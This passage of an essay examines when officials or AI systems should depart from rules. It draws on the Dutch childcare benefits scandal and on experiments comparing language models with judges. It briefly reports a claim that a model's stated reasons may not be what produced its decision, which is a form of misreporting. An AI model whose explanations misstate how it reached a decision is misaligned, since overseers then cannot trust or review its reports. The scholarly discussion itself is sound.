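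In other cases, such as the ambulance, the facts are complete, but applying the rule would not serve its purpose. An official who lets the ambulance in needs a view of what the ban is for, and the facts alone may not supply one. An electric delivery van is harmless if the aim is clean air, but as dangerous as any other van if the aim is safety.

The hardest cases are those where the facts are complete and the rule serves its purpose, but the result is still unacceptable. In this report, an *intolerable output* is a result that follows correctly from the system's rules but that a responsible decision-maker judges unacceptable. In these cases, the decision-maker has concluded that the rule's purpose does not justify the result, which may contradict what the legislature decided.

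Officials can easily confuse these grounds. A judge may say she released a high-scoring defendant because the score leaves out something about him, when she really thinks the threshold is too harsh for everyone. If she would still override the score even if the model included the missing fact, the disagreement is about values.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

All three grounds arose in the Netherlands, where the state has paid parents an allowance towards their childcare costs since 2005. Parents estimated the costs, the tax office paid an advance with little checking, and parents paid the remainder themselves. Officials checked the claims afterwards, sometimes up to five years later. Parents who could not prove that they had paid the full cost generally lost the whole year's allowance. According to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission,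 which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, some families had received about €30,000 a year and had to repay several years' worth, although the errors were much smaller.

The table shows an invented family with childcare costs of €12,000 and an allowance of €9,000. It compares what the family would repay under the strict rule, under a rule that forgives gaps of up to 5 percent, and under a rule that reduces the allowance in proportion to the costs proved.

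| Costs the family can prove | Repayment, all or nothing | Repayment, 95% threshold | Repayment, proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| €11,520 (96%) | €9,000 | €0 | €360 |
| €11,280 (94%) | €9,000 | €9,000 | €540 |
| €6,000 (50%) | €9,000 | €9,000 | €4,500 |

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how the tax office defended its severity in court. The office argued that if officials merely reduced the allowance to match the proven costs, a parent who overstated them would have nothing to lose. Suppose that an inflated claim brings in an extra €500 and that officials check one file in ten. Under the proportionate rule, a dishonest parent can expect to gain 0.9 × €500 = €450. Under the strict rule, the same parent also has a one-in-ten chance of losing €9,000, so the expected result is a loss of €450. The strict rule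 therefore gave dishonest parents a reason not to inflate their claims, but it imposed the same risk on parents who had made an honest mistake.

The office also opposed a threshold such as 95 percent. It argued that the law did not provide for one, that any figure would be arbitrary, and that parents might adjust their behaviour to it. The table supports the objection about arbitrariness, since a difference of two percentage points in proof is worth €9,000. But that objection applies to sudden cut-offs in general, and the strict rule's cut-off is worse.

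The Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for these cases, upheld the strict reading for years. Under Article 26 of the benefits law, if the office reduced a parent's advance, the parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery". In 2011 the court held that a contract with a childminder did not count if it left out the hourly rate, the number of hours and the duration, so the parent was not entitled to an allowance. In 2013 it rejected an appeal from a mother who said repayment had caused her serious financial hardship. Dutch administrative law generally forbids decisions whose harm is disproportionate to their purpose, but the court held that the benefits law left no room for this principle. In 2016 it confirmed that officials could consider neither the costs a parent had already paid nor her personal circumstances.

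On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position without any change in the law. The judges now held that a parent who had paid part of the childcare costs could receive part of the allowance, because its size depended on those costs, and that officials had to weigh the harm to the parent. They accepted that deterrence mattered but denied that it could justify the loss of the whole allowance. They also noted that they had seen how serious the consequences were from the many similar cases they had heard over the years. The legislature added a broader hardship clause in July 2020, and the government resigned the following January. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021), the head of the court's judicial division apologises for having taken "a strict line for too long".

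The office may never have applied the law correctly. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argues in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that the law did not oblige the office to reclaim everything. The government's lawyers had advised it to assess each case on its facts. If Marseille is right, officials needed a better reading of the law rather than permission to depart from it. But by 2017 the highest court had repeatedly assured officials that the strict reading was correct. Hart could describe the 2019 ruling as a choice between two readings that the text allowed. Dworkin would probably say that the principle of proportionality had always bound the judges. Dworkin's view fits the apology better, though judges can also apologise for choosing badly.

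Aristotle's advice to decide as the legislator would have done gives no clear answer here. In 2004 the Council of State's advisory division recommended a general hardship clause. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the benefits office to apply the rules mechanically and exceptions would disrupt that. Parliament considered a general clause but dropped it. The legislators had thought about exceptions and decided against them, but they had probably not imagined bankrupting a family over a missing signature. An official following Aristotle's advice would have had to choose between what the legislators decided and how they would have felt about the result.

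### The harm done by the scoring model

The tax office also did a different kind of harm by using an algorithm to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model, in use from 2013, that scored each application for its risk of inaccuracy. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores. Officials who handled the selected files could not see what a score was based on. According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), the privacy regulator fined the office for keeping records of people's second nationality and using them when deciding whom to investigate.

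The model affected which parents were checked, and the repayment rule determined how much a mistake cost them. Suppose officials check 30 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, and one file in ten in each group has a small error. If parents must repay €9,000 for each error found, the average loss is €270 per parent in the first group and €90 in the second. If the repayment falls to €540, the average losses fall to €16.20 and €5.40, but the first group still loses three times as much. Removing citizenship from the model would make the checks fairer, but a Dutch parent found to have a missing signature would still owe €9,000.

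Amnesty International attributes only some of the harm to the model, and people, rather than the model, selected many of the victims. An anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, assuming that 80 percent of them were "bad". In the best-known case, the team eventually found no fraud.

### What makes a result intolerable?

Officials who may set aside a rule only when the result is intolerable need a way to recognise such results. One test is whether the result violates a right. This test is the easiest to write down in advance, since constitutions and treaties already list rights, and developers can bar a system from using a particular input, such as nationality. But a list of rights covers only the wrongs its drafters foresaw. Dutch parents appealed to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions. Under the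 Convention, a court examines whether an interference with possessions strikes a fair balance, considering factors such as how much people lose, whether they acted in good faith and what they have left to live on. The Council of State did not consider these questions because it held that an advance payment was not a possession. The Venice Commission points out that families had to live on these payments for years before anyone checked whether they were entitled to them.

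Another test is whether the result is absurd in light of the rule's purpose. Lawyers often cite a law of medieval Bologna that punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. Commentators agreed that it did not apply to a surgeon who treated someone who had collapsed there. Legislators can state a rule's purpose and list the obvious exceptions, but they cannot list the ones nobody has thought of. In the Dutch affair, this test would have helped a parent who had clearly paid for real childcare but whose contract lacked a signature, since the paperwork existed to establish those facts. It would have helped less if a parent had paid only half the costs, because a harsh penalty in that case did serve to deter others.

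The gross disproportion test also covers that parent. Marseille finds it out of all proportion to make someone repay €10,000 because they cannot justify €10. This test comes closest to arithmetic. In April 2019, six months before the court changed its position, it ruled that a gap of about 1 percent was too small to justify cancelling the allowance of a parent who had proved €11,775.56 of €11,891 in costs.

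A legislature could generalise from such cases and cap repayments at five times the amount a person cannot prove. A computer could apply this cap, and the invented family with a gap of €480 would then repay at most €2,400. But the cap does not depend on how the repayment would affect a household. One household could pay €2,400 out of its savings, while another might be evicted. Legislators could add income, debts and illness to the formula, but any test precise enough for a computer to apply is another rule, and it will eventually give the wrong result in a case they did not foresee.

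The German jurist Gustav Radbruch proposed a much stricter test for setting aside a law in 1946, when courts had to decide what to do with the laws of the Nazi state. Under Radbruch's formula, enacted law takes priority even when it is unjust, unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. A law whose makers deliberately rejected equality was never law. German courts later drew on the formula when they convicted border guards who had shot people fleeing East Germany. Legislators can partly write down what it means to reject equality, for example by forbidding laws that strip an ethnic group of its rights, but they cannot do the same for intolerability because the formula contains no measure of it.

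Radbruch's formula also differs from equity in that it invalidates a law for everyone, whereas equity leaves the law in force and corrects one result. Few people would say that the Dutch repayment rule was so unjust that it was not law. But the formula is still a useful reminder that an official's belief that a rule is unjust is not alone sufficient reason to ignore it. Radbruch had seen the harm judges could do with bad laws, and he still gave great weight to legal certainty.

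### The case for keeping to the rule

Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) accepts that rules sometimes give bad results and defends following them anyway. If officials dropped a rule whenever they disliked the result, they would be deciding each case on its merits, and the rule would make no difference. Rules let people predict what the state will do and plan around it. They also make officials treat people equally, which for Schauer can mean treating them alike even when they differ. A fixed retirement age for airline pilots forces out some who could fly safely for another decade, but it avoids leaving an examiner to decide which pilots are too old to fly.

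Schauer's other reason is distrust of the people who would make the exceptions. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 40 of 1,000 cases. Officials allowed to depart from it correct 30 of these, but they also wrongly depart from it in 5 percent of the other 960 cases. That leaves 10 of the original mistakes and adds 48 new ones, for a total of 58 instead of 40. These officials are right about 95 percent of ordinary cases and 75 percent of exceptional ones, yet the public would be better off if they had followed the rule.

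This is a powerful argument, and parts of the Dutch affair support it. Officials had discretion to decide whether parents had acted with malice or gross negligence, which determined whether a family could get a personal repayment plan. Between 2012 and 2019 they applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. The Venice Commission reports that it was unjustified in 94 percent of cases, often because officials had no clear evidence or had not properly recorded a reason. They were also under financial pressure, because their office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. More discretion seems unlikely to have made these officials kinder.

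But the strict rule had few of the benefits that Schauer describes. Parents could hardly plan around a demand that arrived years after they had spent the money. Equal treatment meant that a family that had proved 94 percent of its costs owed as much as one that had proved nothing. Counting mistakes also ignores how bad they are. If each of the rule's 40 mistakes costs a family €9,000, the total is €360,000. With discretion, 10 of those mistakes remain, and officials also make 48 needless exceptions. If each exception costs the treasury €500, the total is €114,000, about a third as much, even though the officials make more mistakes.

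That result depends on the exceptions being lenient. Aristotle's equitable person is "ready to take less than his due" even with the law on his side, and a tax office can do the same because it is the creditor. Exceptions that increase a penalty need a much stronger defence, and so do lenient exceptions that shift the danger to somebody else, as when a judge releases a defendant who may attack a neighbour.

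A defender of rules can also reply, largely correctly, that the Dutch needed a better rule. A proportionate formula would have prevented most of the ruinous repayments without requiring officials to show mercy. Exceptions might even have delayed the reform, if quietly helping the worst-hit families had meant fewer complaints. But the strict approach lasted until 2019 even though almost no exceptions were available, and a hardship clause could have protected some families in the meantime.

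Even a generous hardship clause mostly helps those who know to ask for it. The Venice Commission notes that many of the families had little experience of administrative procedures and could get help only from a central telephone line. After the national ombudsman recommended compensation in 2017, the government left parents to apply for it. When officials keep granting the same exception, changing the rule will also help the people who never asked.

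## Could an AI system make these judgments itself?

The case for letting officials depart from rules relies on their ability to respond to facts nobody anticipated. Older algorithms cannot do this because they read only the fields in a database. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can read the whole file, including a mother's letter explaining why a signature is missing. If it could also judge when to depart from a rule, one common reason for keeping an official in the process would no longer apply.

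Judges already use such models for smaller tasks. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner cited surveys suggesting that most American federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Posner and others have also run experiments in which models decide whole cases that human judges had already decided.

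### A war crimes appeal

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a senior officer, had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received an earlier tribunal decision that required no such proof, which supported the conviction, while the others received one that did require it, which supported overturning the conviction. The researchers also made the defendant either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

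In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) put the same case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model when they began. They ran it 25 times on each of the four versions and compared it with the judges and with 91 law students who had taken the same test. Some documents were too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. These rates are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

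| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Unlike GPT-4o, the judges treated the two defendants very differently. Most of the disagreement between the judges and GPT-4o comes from the first row, where the law favoured conviction and the defendant had behaved well since the war. However, GPT-4o followed precedent only moderately. It upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs in which the precedent pointed to reversal, more often than the students did. It was free to do so because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding.

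Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the judges by telling it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Its opinions then mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but gave it no weight. When asked to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, the model forecast 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case.

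Legal scholars call the model's style *formalism*, which means deciding cases by the legal materials alone. *Legal realists* argue that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them, and some think they should. On that reading, the judges in the first row were using something like Aristotle's equity.

That is a generous reading of this experiment. With a sympathetic defendant, the judges upheld the conviction 40 percent of the time when the precedent supported it and 83 percent of the time when the precedent was against it. No idea of justice explains why a precedent in the defendant's favour would make judges more likely to uphold a conviction. Chance might explain it, because the 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, about eight to each on average. The defendants also differed in nationality, which may have influenced some judges. Remorse is usually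 a reason for a shorter sentence rather than an acquittal, though Posner and Saran accept that a judge might treat it as evidence of what the defendant had intended. In three cases, the judge's written reasons supported the opposite verdict, which is hard to call equity even though the judges had only an hour.

### A car accident in another state

The second experiment involves more ordinary law, and the judges' decisions in it are easier to defend. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated a study that Spamann and Daniel Klerman had run on 61 federal judges. In the case, a woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The accident happens in one of these states, and both people live in the other.

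The judge has to decide which state's law applies. Half of the versions take place in Wyoming, which has a clear rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The rest take place in South Dakota, whose looser standard favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which person was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

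In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law that the researchers had designated as correct. The judges did so 52 percent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. The table breaks down the judges' results, again calculated from the reported differences.

| Court and place of accident | Correct law | Followed by judges, sympathetic plaintiff | Followed by judges, sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
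| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota, accident in Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota, accident in Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 18% | 33% |

The 61 judges were spread over eight versions, about eight to each, so a single judge can typically move a version's percentage by about 12 points. The average of the eight percentages is 61, compared with 52 for all the judges pooled, because more judges happened to receive the versions in which compliance was low, but both figures reflect poorly on the judges.

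But their departures from the law tended to favor the woman. Averaging the rows equally, they followed the law 76 percent of the time when it gave her full compensation and 46 percent of the time when it imposed the cap. If they had merely been guessing or misreading the file, they should have erred about equally often in both directions. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, describe this as a degree of "pro-plaintiff bias". Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have been doing justice, because they were unwilling to leave a disfigured woman with a third of what she had lost. Both descriptions fit the numbers, and choosing between them depends on whether the cap is unjust. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. The Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment, but it relied on the right to a jury trial rather than fairness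 to victims.

The South Dakota decisions may not have departed from the law. One judge applied Kansas law because the car was rented there, the accident happened there and the woman received all her treatment there. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard allows this reasoning. If so, the judge used weak discretion in Dworkin's sense and reached a different but permissible answer. Wyoming's rule doesn't allow such discretion, but two-thirds of the judges disregarded the rule when the accident happened in Kansas and the plaintiff was sympathetic.

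If those judges were correcting an unjust rule, most did it without saying so, since few opinions mentioned what the cap would cost her. No judge in the war crimes case mentioned sympathy either. Even if the rule was unjust, relying on a doubtful argument about where people lived is a poor way to exercise equity, because it doesn't give a higher court a departure from the rule to review or legislators a reason to change the rule, as departing openly would.

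Posner and Saran also ran the case on seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, chose the designated law every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 percent, o4-mini in 79 percent, Llama 4 Maverick in 75 percent, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50 percent. GPT-4.1's rate was 50 percent because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the court's own law required. GPT-4o and the two Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges had, but the two strongest models did not.

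This shows rapid progress at applying law. It is weaker evidence about discretion, because the researchers asked the model only to determine which state's law applied and had fixed the answer in advance. A model could score 100 percent without being able to recognise when a rule ought to be set aside.

### Law or justice, but not a balance

Katz and Zamir (2026) tested that ability more directly in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. Their six experiments used short case descriptions in which a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular case. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions.

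The human participants balanced the legal rules against justice. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide justly. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider how sympathetic the parties were, or to predict what a judge would do, but remained far more rigid than people.

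A system like this would probably have failed in the Dutch benefits affair under either instruction. An instruction to apply the law would have led it to reclaim the full €9,000 from a family that could prove 96 percent of its costs. If it were told to be just instead, it might have cancelled repayments without considering the need to deter inflated claims. The court's 2019 ruling took account of both law and justice, but the court had applied the strict reading for years before that, so human judges can be rigid too. The judges had many similar cases to learn from, while the models in these experiments saw one case at a time.

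Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes a related difference between people and GPT-4o in contract disputes. When the other party to a contract faced real hardship, people sometimes waived their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right.

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. A defendant's outcome would then no longer depend on which judge was sitting that day. But the consistency holds only within a single model. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked various models whether a client should break a contract when paying compensation would cost less than keeping the promise. On identical facts, one model recommended a breach 3.9 percent of the time and another 100 percent of the time. Telling the models to act as attorneys made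 some more likely to recommend a breach and others less likely. A court that adopted one of these systems would treat its litigants alike, but choosing a different system could nearly reverse how it treated them.

### Who decides when a model's principles conflict?

The differences between models arise partly in training. Developers often write down principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and then have annotators, who may be people or other models, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Suppose a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One answer lists the possible causes, including a brain tumour, and another gently recommends seeing a doctor. The first may be more informative and the second less frightening, so an annotator who picks one is also deciding which principle matters more.

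Buyl and colleagues call this latitude *alignment discretion*, and they devised a way to measure it. For each pair of answers, they ask which answer each principle favours, if either. There are three possible results:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other one.
- *Conflict*: at least one principle favours each answer.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer.

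When the principles agree, they determine the choice. When they conflict, the annotator decides which one takes priority, and when none of them favors either option, the annotator decides without guidance.

Buyl and colleagues applied this to two public datasets of human choices, PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs.

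They then measured how annotators used their latitude. *Discretion arbitrariness* is the share of consensus cases in which an annotator with a preference chose the answer that the principles opposed. For conflicts, they counted how often each principle prevailed over each of the others. They turned these counts into priority weights in much the same way as chess ratings turn wins and losses into scores. If principle *c* has weight *w* and principle *c′* has weight *w′*, the estimated probability that the annotator sides with *c* is

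1 / (1 + e^(*w′* − *w*)).

Equal weights give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Finally, *discretion discrepancy* is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. It is zero when their rankings match, and would average 50 percent if one ranking were random.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with people, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with people, PKU |
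|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 trained with a reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

A *reward model* is a program that learns to imitate annotators' choices, and developers use its scores to train the language model. The reward models reproduced people's priorities fairly well, but the language models trained on their scores did not. Llama-3's discrepancy on HH-RLHF was 69 percent before this training and 71 percent after. On the same data, GPT-4o ranked about 74 of the 210 pairs of principles in the opposite order from people. The human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, while the commercial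 models tended to put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views first.

"Arbitrariness" is a harsh word for some of the annotators' departures from these 21 principles, because they had not worked from them. A person who went against the principles may have been following other instructions or a sensible principle missing from the list. GPT-4o's near-perfect score means little, because GPT-4o also determined what each principle favoured, so the score mostly measures its consistency with its own judgments. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that even deciding whether an answer is cruel takes some discretion.

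The discrepancy figures have the same ambiguity as the judging experiments, because they show that people and models rank principles differently but not which ranking is better. The human annotators put protecting free speech near the bottom, in a dataset meant to teach models to avoid harm. Buyl and colleagues consider this low priority a serious fault. A model that ranked free speech higher than the annotators did would score worse on their measure but might have better judgment.

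### Principles do not apply themselves

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that no list of principles a developer writes could completely remove this discretion. The argument comes from *hermeneutics*, the study of interpretation. On this view, people work out what a principle demands partly by considering the case in front of them, rather than learning its full meaning first and then applying it mechanically. Someone applying "avoid harm" must still decide whether a frightening but accurate diagnosis is a harm, and a further principle about diagnoses would also need interpreting. Hart made much the same point about the rule "no vehicles in the park".

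Razeghi adds that the training data don't show these interpretations. In a written opinion, a judge at least claims to explain how they weighed competing principles, but an annotator's label only marks one answer as better. A dataset can therefore appear to follow a company's stated principles even though annotators made many of the important choices on other grounds.

The argument also matters for testing, because many tests ask a model to assess fixed answers that somebody else wrote. In use, the model writes its own answers, and may ask a question, refuse or hedge in ways not found in the fixed answers. Razeghi bounds the resulting error using the *total variation distance* between the two sets of answers, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any group of answers. If each answer either passes or fails, the failure rates in the test and in use can differ by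 at most this distance. With a distance of 0.3, a model that fails 2 percent of the time in testing could fail up to 32 percent of the time in use, and the test alone cannot show whether the true rate is far lower.

In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) similarly argue that language models cannot eliminate the need for human judgment in constitutional law. The hermeneutic argument shows that applying a principle always takes judgment, whether a caseworker or a chatbot applies it, but it does not establish that a person has to supply that judgment. If that depends on who interprets better, the answer could change as models improve.

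### What would defeat the argument from competence?

Many objections to AI judges describe what models could not do when researchers tested them. Wang's resolution problem, for example, is that current agents cannot revise their own goals to settle a hard choice. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". Such objections may be correct but soon become outdated. Stronger models have already replaced the ones Katz and Zamir tested, so we cannot infer from their results whether today's best systems balance law and justice.

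Posner and Saran give reasons to expect the difficulty to last. Models learn from published opinions, in which judges rarely give their real reasons, and from textbooks that idealise judging. Developers may also train models to respect the rule of law in ways that discourage exceptions. Posner argued in his lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

These obstacles are real but do not look permanent. The models that avoided the damages cap had acquired something like the judges' reluctance without anyone asking for it. Katz and Zamir's models could identify what justice required when told to look for it, but they could not give it some weight without giving it all the weight. It seems developers could train them to do so. As for hidden reasons, the judges in both experiments also failed to mention considerations that appear to have influenced them.

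Some objections to AI judgment would remain even if models judged well. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects even to a system that accurately predicts a good judge's decisions, and Posner wants a human to decide the close calls "so we can argue about it". Someone who defends human discretion only because people judge better is in a weaker position, and should be able to say what results would change their mind.

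One such result would be a graded response to hardship. Researchers could give a model hundreds of invented benefit files and ask it to decide each as a good judge would, without telling it to favour law or justice. They would vary how much the family could prove, how much it would have to repay and whether it had acted honestly. A model that can balance should grant relief more often as the penalty becomes more disproportionate to the fault, and less often as the evidence of cheating gets stronger. Rewording the instructions should make little difference. If a family's honesty is the deciding factor in the model's explanation, removing the evidence of honesty should change the decision.

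Katz proposes assessing systems on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness, which at least avoids treating one group's answers as the correct ones. Agreement with the average judge would be a poor measure, since the average judge may be wrong. Experienced judges and people who have been through such cases could compare decisions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. A harder test would be to give a model the Dutch rulings up to 2017 and see whether it would reject the repayments, as the court later did. Most current models were probably trained on text about the scandal, so a fair version would need a similar but invented legal history.

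The last test would have to be in real use, where a model writes its own decisions and someone follows up on the results. In the earlier example, a rule gave the wrong result in 40 of 1,000 cases, and officials with discretion raised the number of mistakes to 58. A model that corrected 30 of the 40 and wrongly departed from the rule in only 1 percent of the other 960 cases would make about 20 mistakes. If it sustained that accuracy across different kinds of cases, without concentrating its mistakes on one group or making the most harmful ones, the argument from competence would fail.

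## Who has the right to decide, and do people want a human to do it?

Suppose a model passes all these tests, and a benefits office that lets it decide claims makes fewer mistakes than one staffed by people. A mother who loses her allowance might still say that a machine had no right to decide. Greater accuracy would not answer her objection, which is about who decides.

### A judge who could be the defendant

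Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that anyone who judges in a democracy should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place, which they call *role-reversibility*. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day face a jury too. They argue that this makes the verdict a kind of self-rule and is among the best reasons for keeping jury trials. A computer never faces prison, so they conclude that courts will be ready for robot judges once there are robot defendants.

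Better technology does not weaken this argument. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, apply it even to machines that produce better consequences than people in every respect. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The second claim is true by definition if mercy means leniency from someone who knows that they might have been the offender. But a family whose €9,000 debt disappears is equally relieved whether or not anyone felt for them. And Dutch judges upheld the strict repayment rule for years, even though they could in principle have claimed childcare allowance themselves.

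Whether human officials meet the standard of role-reversibility also depends on how likely the reversal has to be. A juror picked at random from the county could plausibly become a defendant, but a senior judge is much less likely to apply for welfare. Officials can easily meet the standard if the reversal only has to be possible, but many fail it if the reversal has to be a realistic prospect.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end is presumably restraint, since people who may be punished under a rule have a reason to keep it mild. Legislators who set the rules for an AI judge would also live under them, so they would have the same reason. This reply seems good for benefits and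 fines, but it is weaker for long prison sentences, where many people value being judged by an equal for its own sake.

### Reasons that anyone could accept

Binns argues that people who exercise power over others must be able to justify it by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, a requirement known as *public justification*. A bank might refuse someone a loan and explain how its scoring model works, and the customer might reject the explanation because she distrusts statistical prediction. If the bank's standards always settled such disputes, her objections would make no difference, but always deferring to the customer's standards would let her veto even a careful and accurate system. Binns thinks both sides should have to appeal to common ground, such as equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity.

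On this view, being right is not enough to give someone the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund argued that even if the Pope knew God's will, the state could not legitimately coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. A highly accurate model has a stronger claim than the Pope, because sceptics can check its record. But the record shows only how well the model predicts an outcome, and citizens may reasonably disagree about whether that was the right outcome to predict.

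The requirement also limits what people can complain about. A tenant who used to get flats because landlords favoured his religion has no public grounds for objecting when a scoring system removes that advantage.

This is a demanding standard, but it doesn't require a human to decide each case. An agency could publish a model's purpose, its error rates and the reasons for its threshold, and so justify its decisions better than a judge who follows a hunch. If an agency can say only that a neural network produced the answer, we may decide that its justification fails, but the remedy might be a simpler model. Public justification probably rules out treating foreign nationality as a sign of dishonesty, but it doesn't settle whether to prefer calibration or equal error rates, because reasonable people disagree. The principles a society shares may also be prejudiced, in which case appealing to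 them would protect the prejudice.

### Someone to answer for the result

Accountability requires a person to justify a decision and to face some sanction if the justification is inadequate. A language model can write a justification, but nobody can discipline it the way voters and courts discipline officials. After the benefits affair became public, the Dutch government resigned and a senior judge apologised.

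The ministers and the judge were answerable because they had power over the rule and had used it badly, even though none of them had processed the families' forms. This suggests that accountability requires someone who controls the system, not necessarily the person who handles the file. A caseworker who must approve 200 scores a day may even weaken accountability by taking the blame for a threshold that somebody else chose.

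Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar conclusion about the European data protection right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. He considers the reasons offered for that right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to secure human involvement before, after and above the decision instead of relying on a person inside it.

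### Huq's case against a general right

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the fullest case against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He acknowledges its appeal with the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

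Huq first asks what a right to a human decision could mean. People choose a model's data and goals, so every automated decision already involves people. To be meaningful, the right must therefore require a person to act after the machine has classified someone. Its defenders then have to explain why human involvement matters so much at that point.

Huq argues that concern for accuracy does not justify a general right to a human decision. American constitutional law requires the process as a whole to keep errors acceptably rare, but does not guarantee any individual a correct result. Machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do. Bringing back a human judge does not remove the conflict between fairness criteria and may just add mistakes. Huq also considers people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machines neglect individual circumstances,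 and the wider effects on society. He finds that none of these supports such a right.

Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision." He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than the fairness criterion of that name, to cover due process, privacy and equality as well. Under this right, Taylor would have a claim to a background check that worked, and a working check would also help people whose files no conscientious person happened to open.

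But Huq thinks the state should not use machines when no measurable outcome captures what the state cares about, or when a decision involves ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments. The second exception could be very large. Huq includes bail among the decisions that machines could feasibly make, yet deciding bail requires a view about how many detentions are worth imposing to prevent one assault. His position is consistent if people settle that ratio in advance and the machine only predicts. Even then, a case may be morally charged in a way that nobody expected, like the ambulance at the park gate, and someone has to notice. Huq's argument refutes a right to a human decision in every case, but people would still have a good deal to do.

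### Amsterdam's Smart Check

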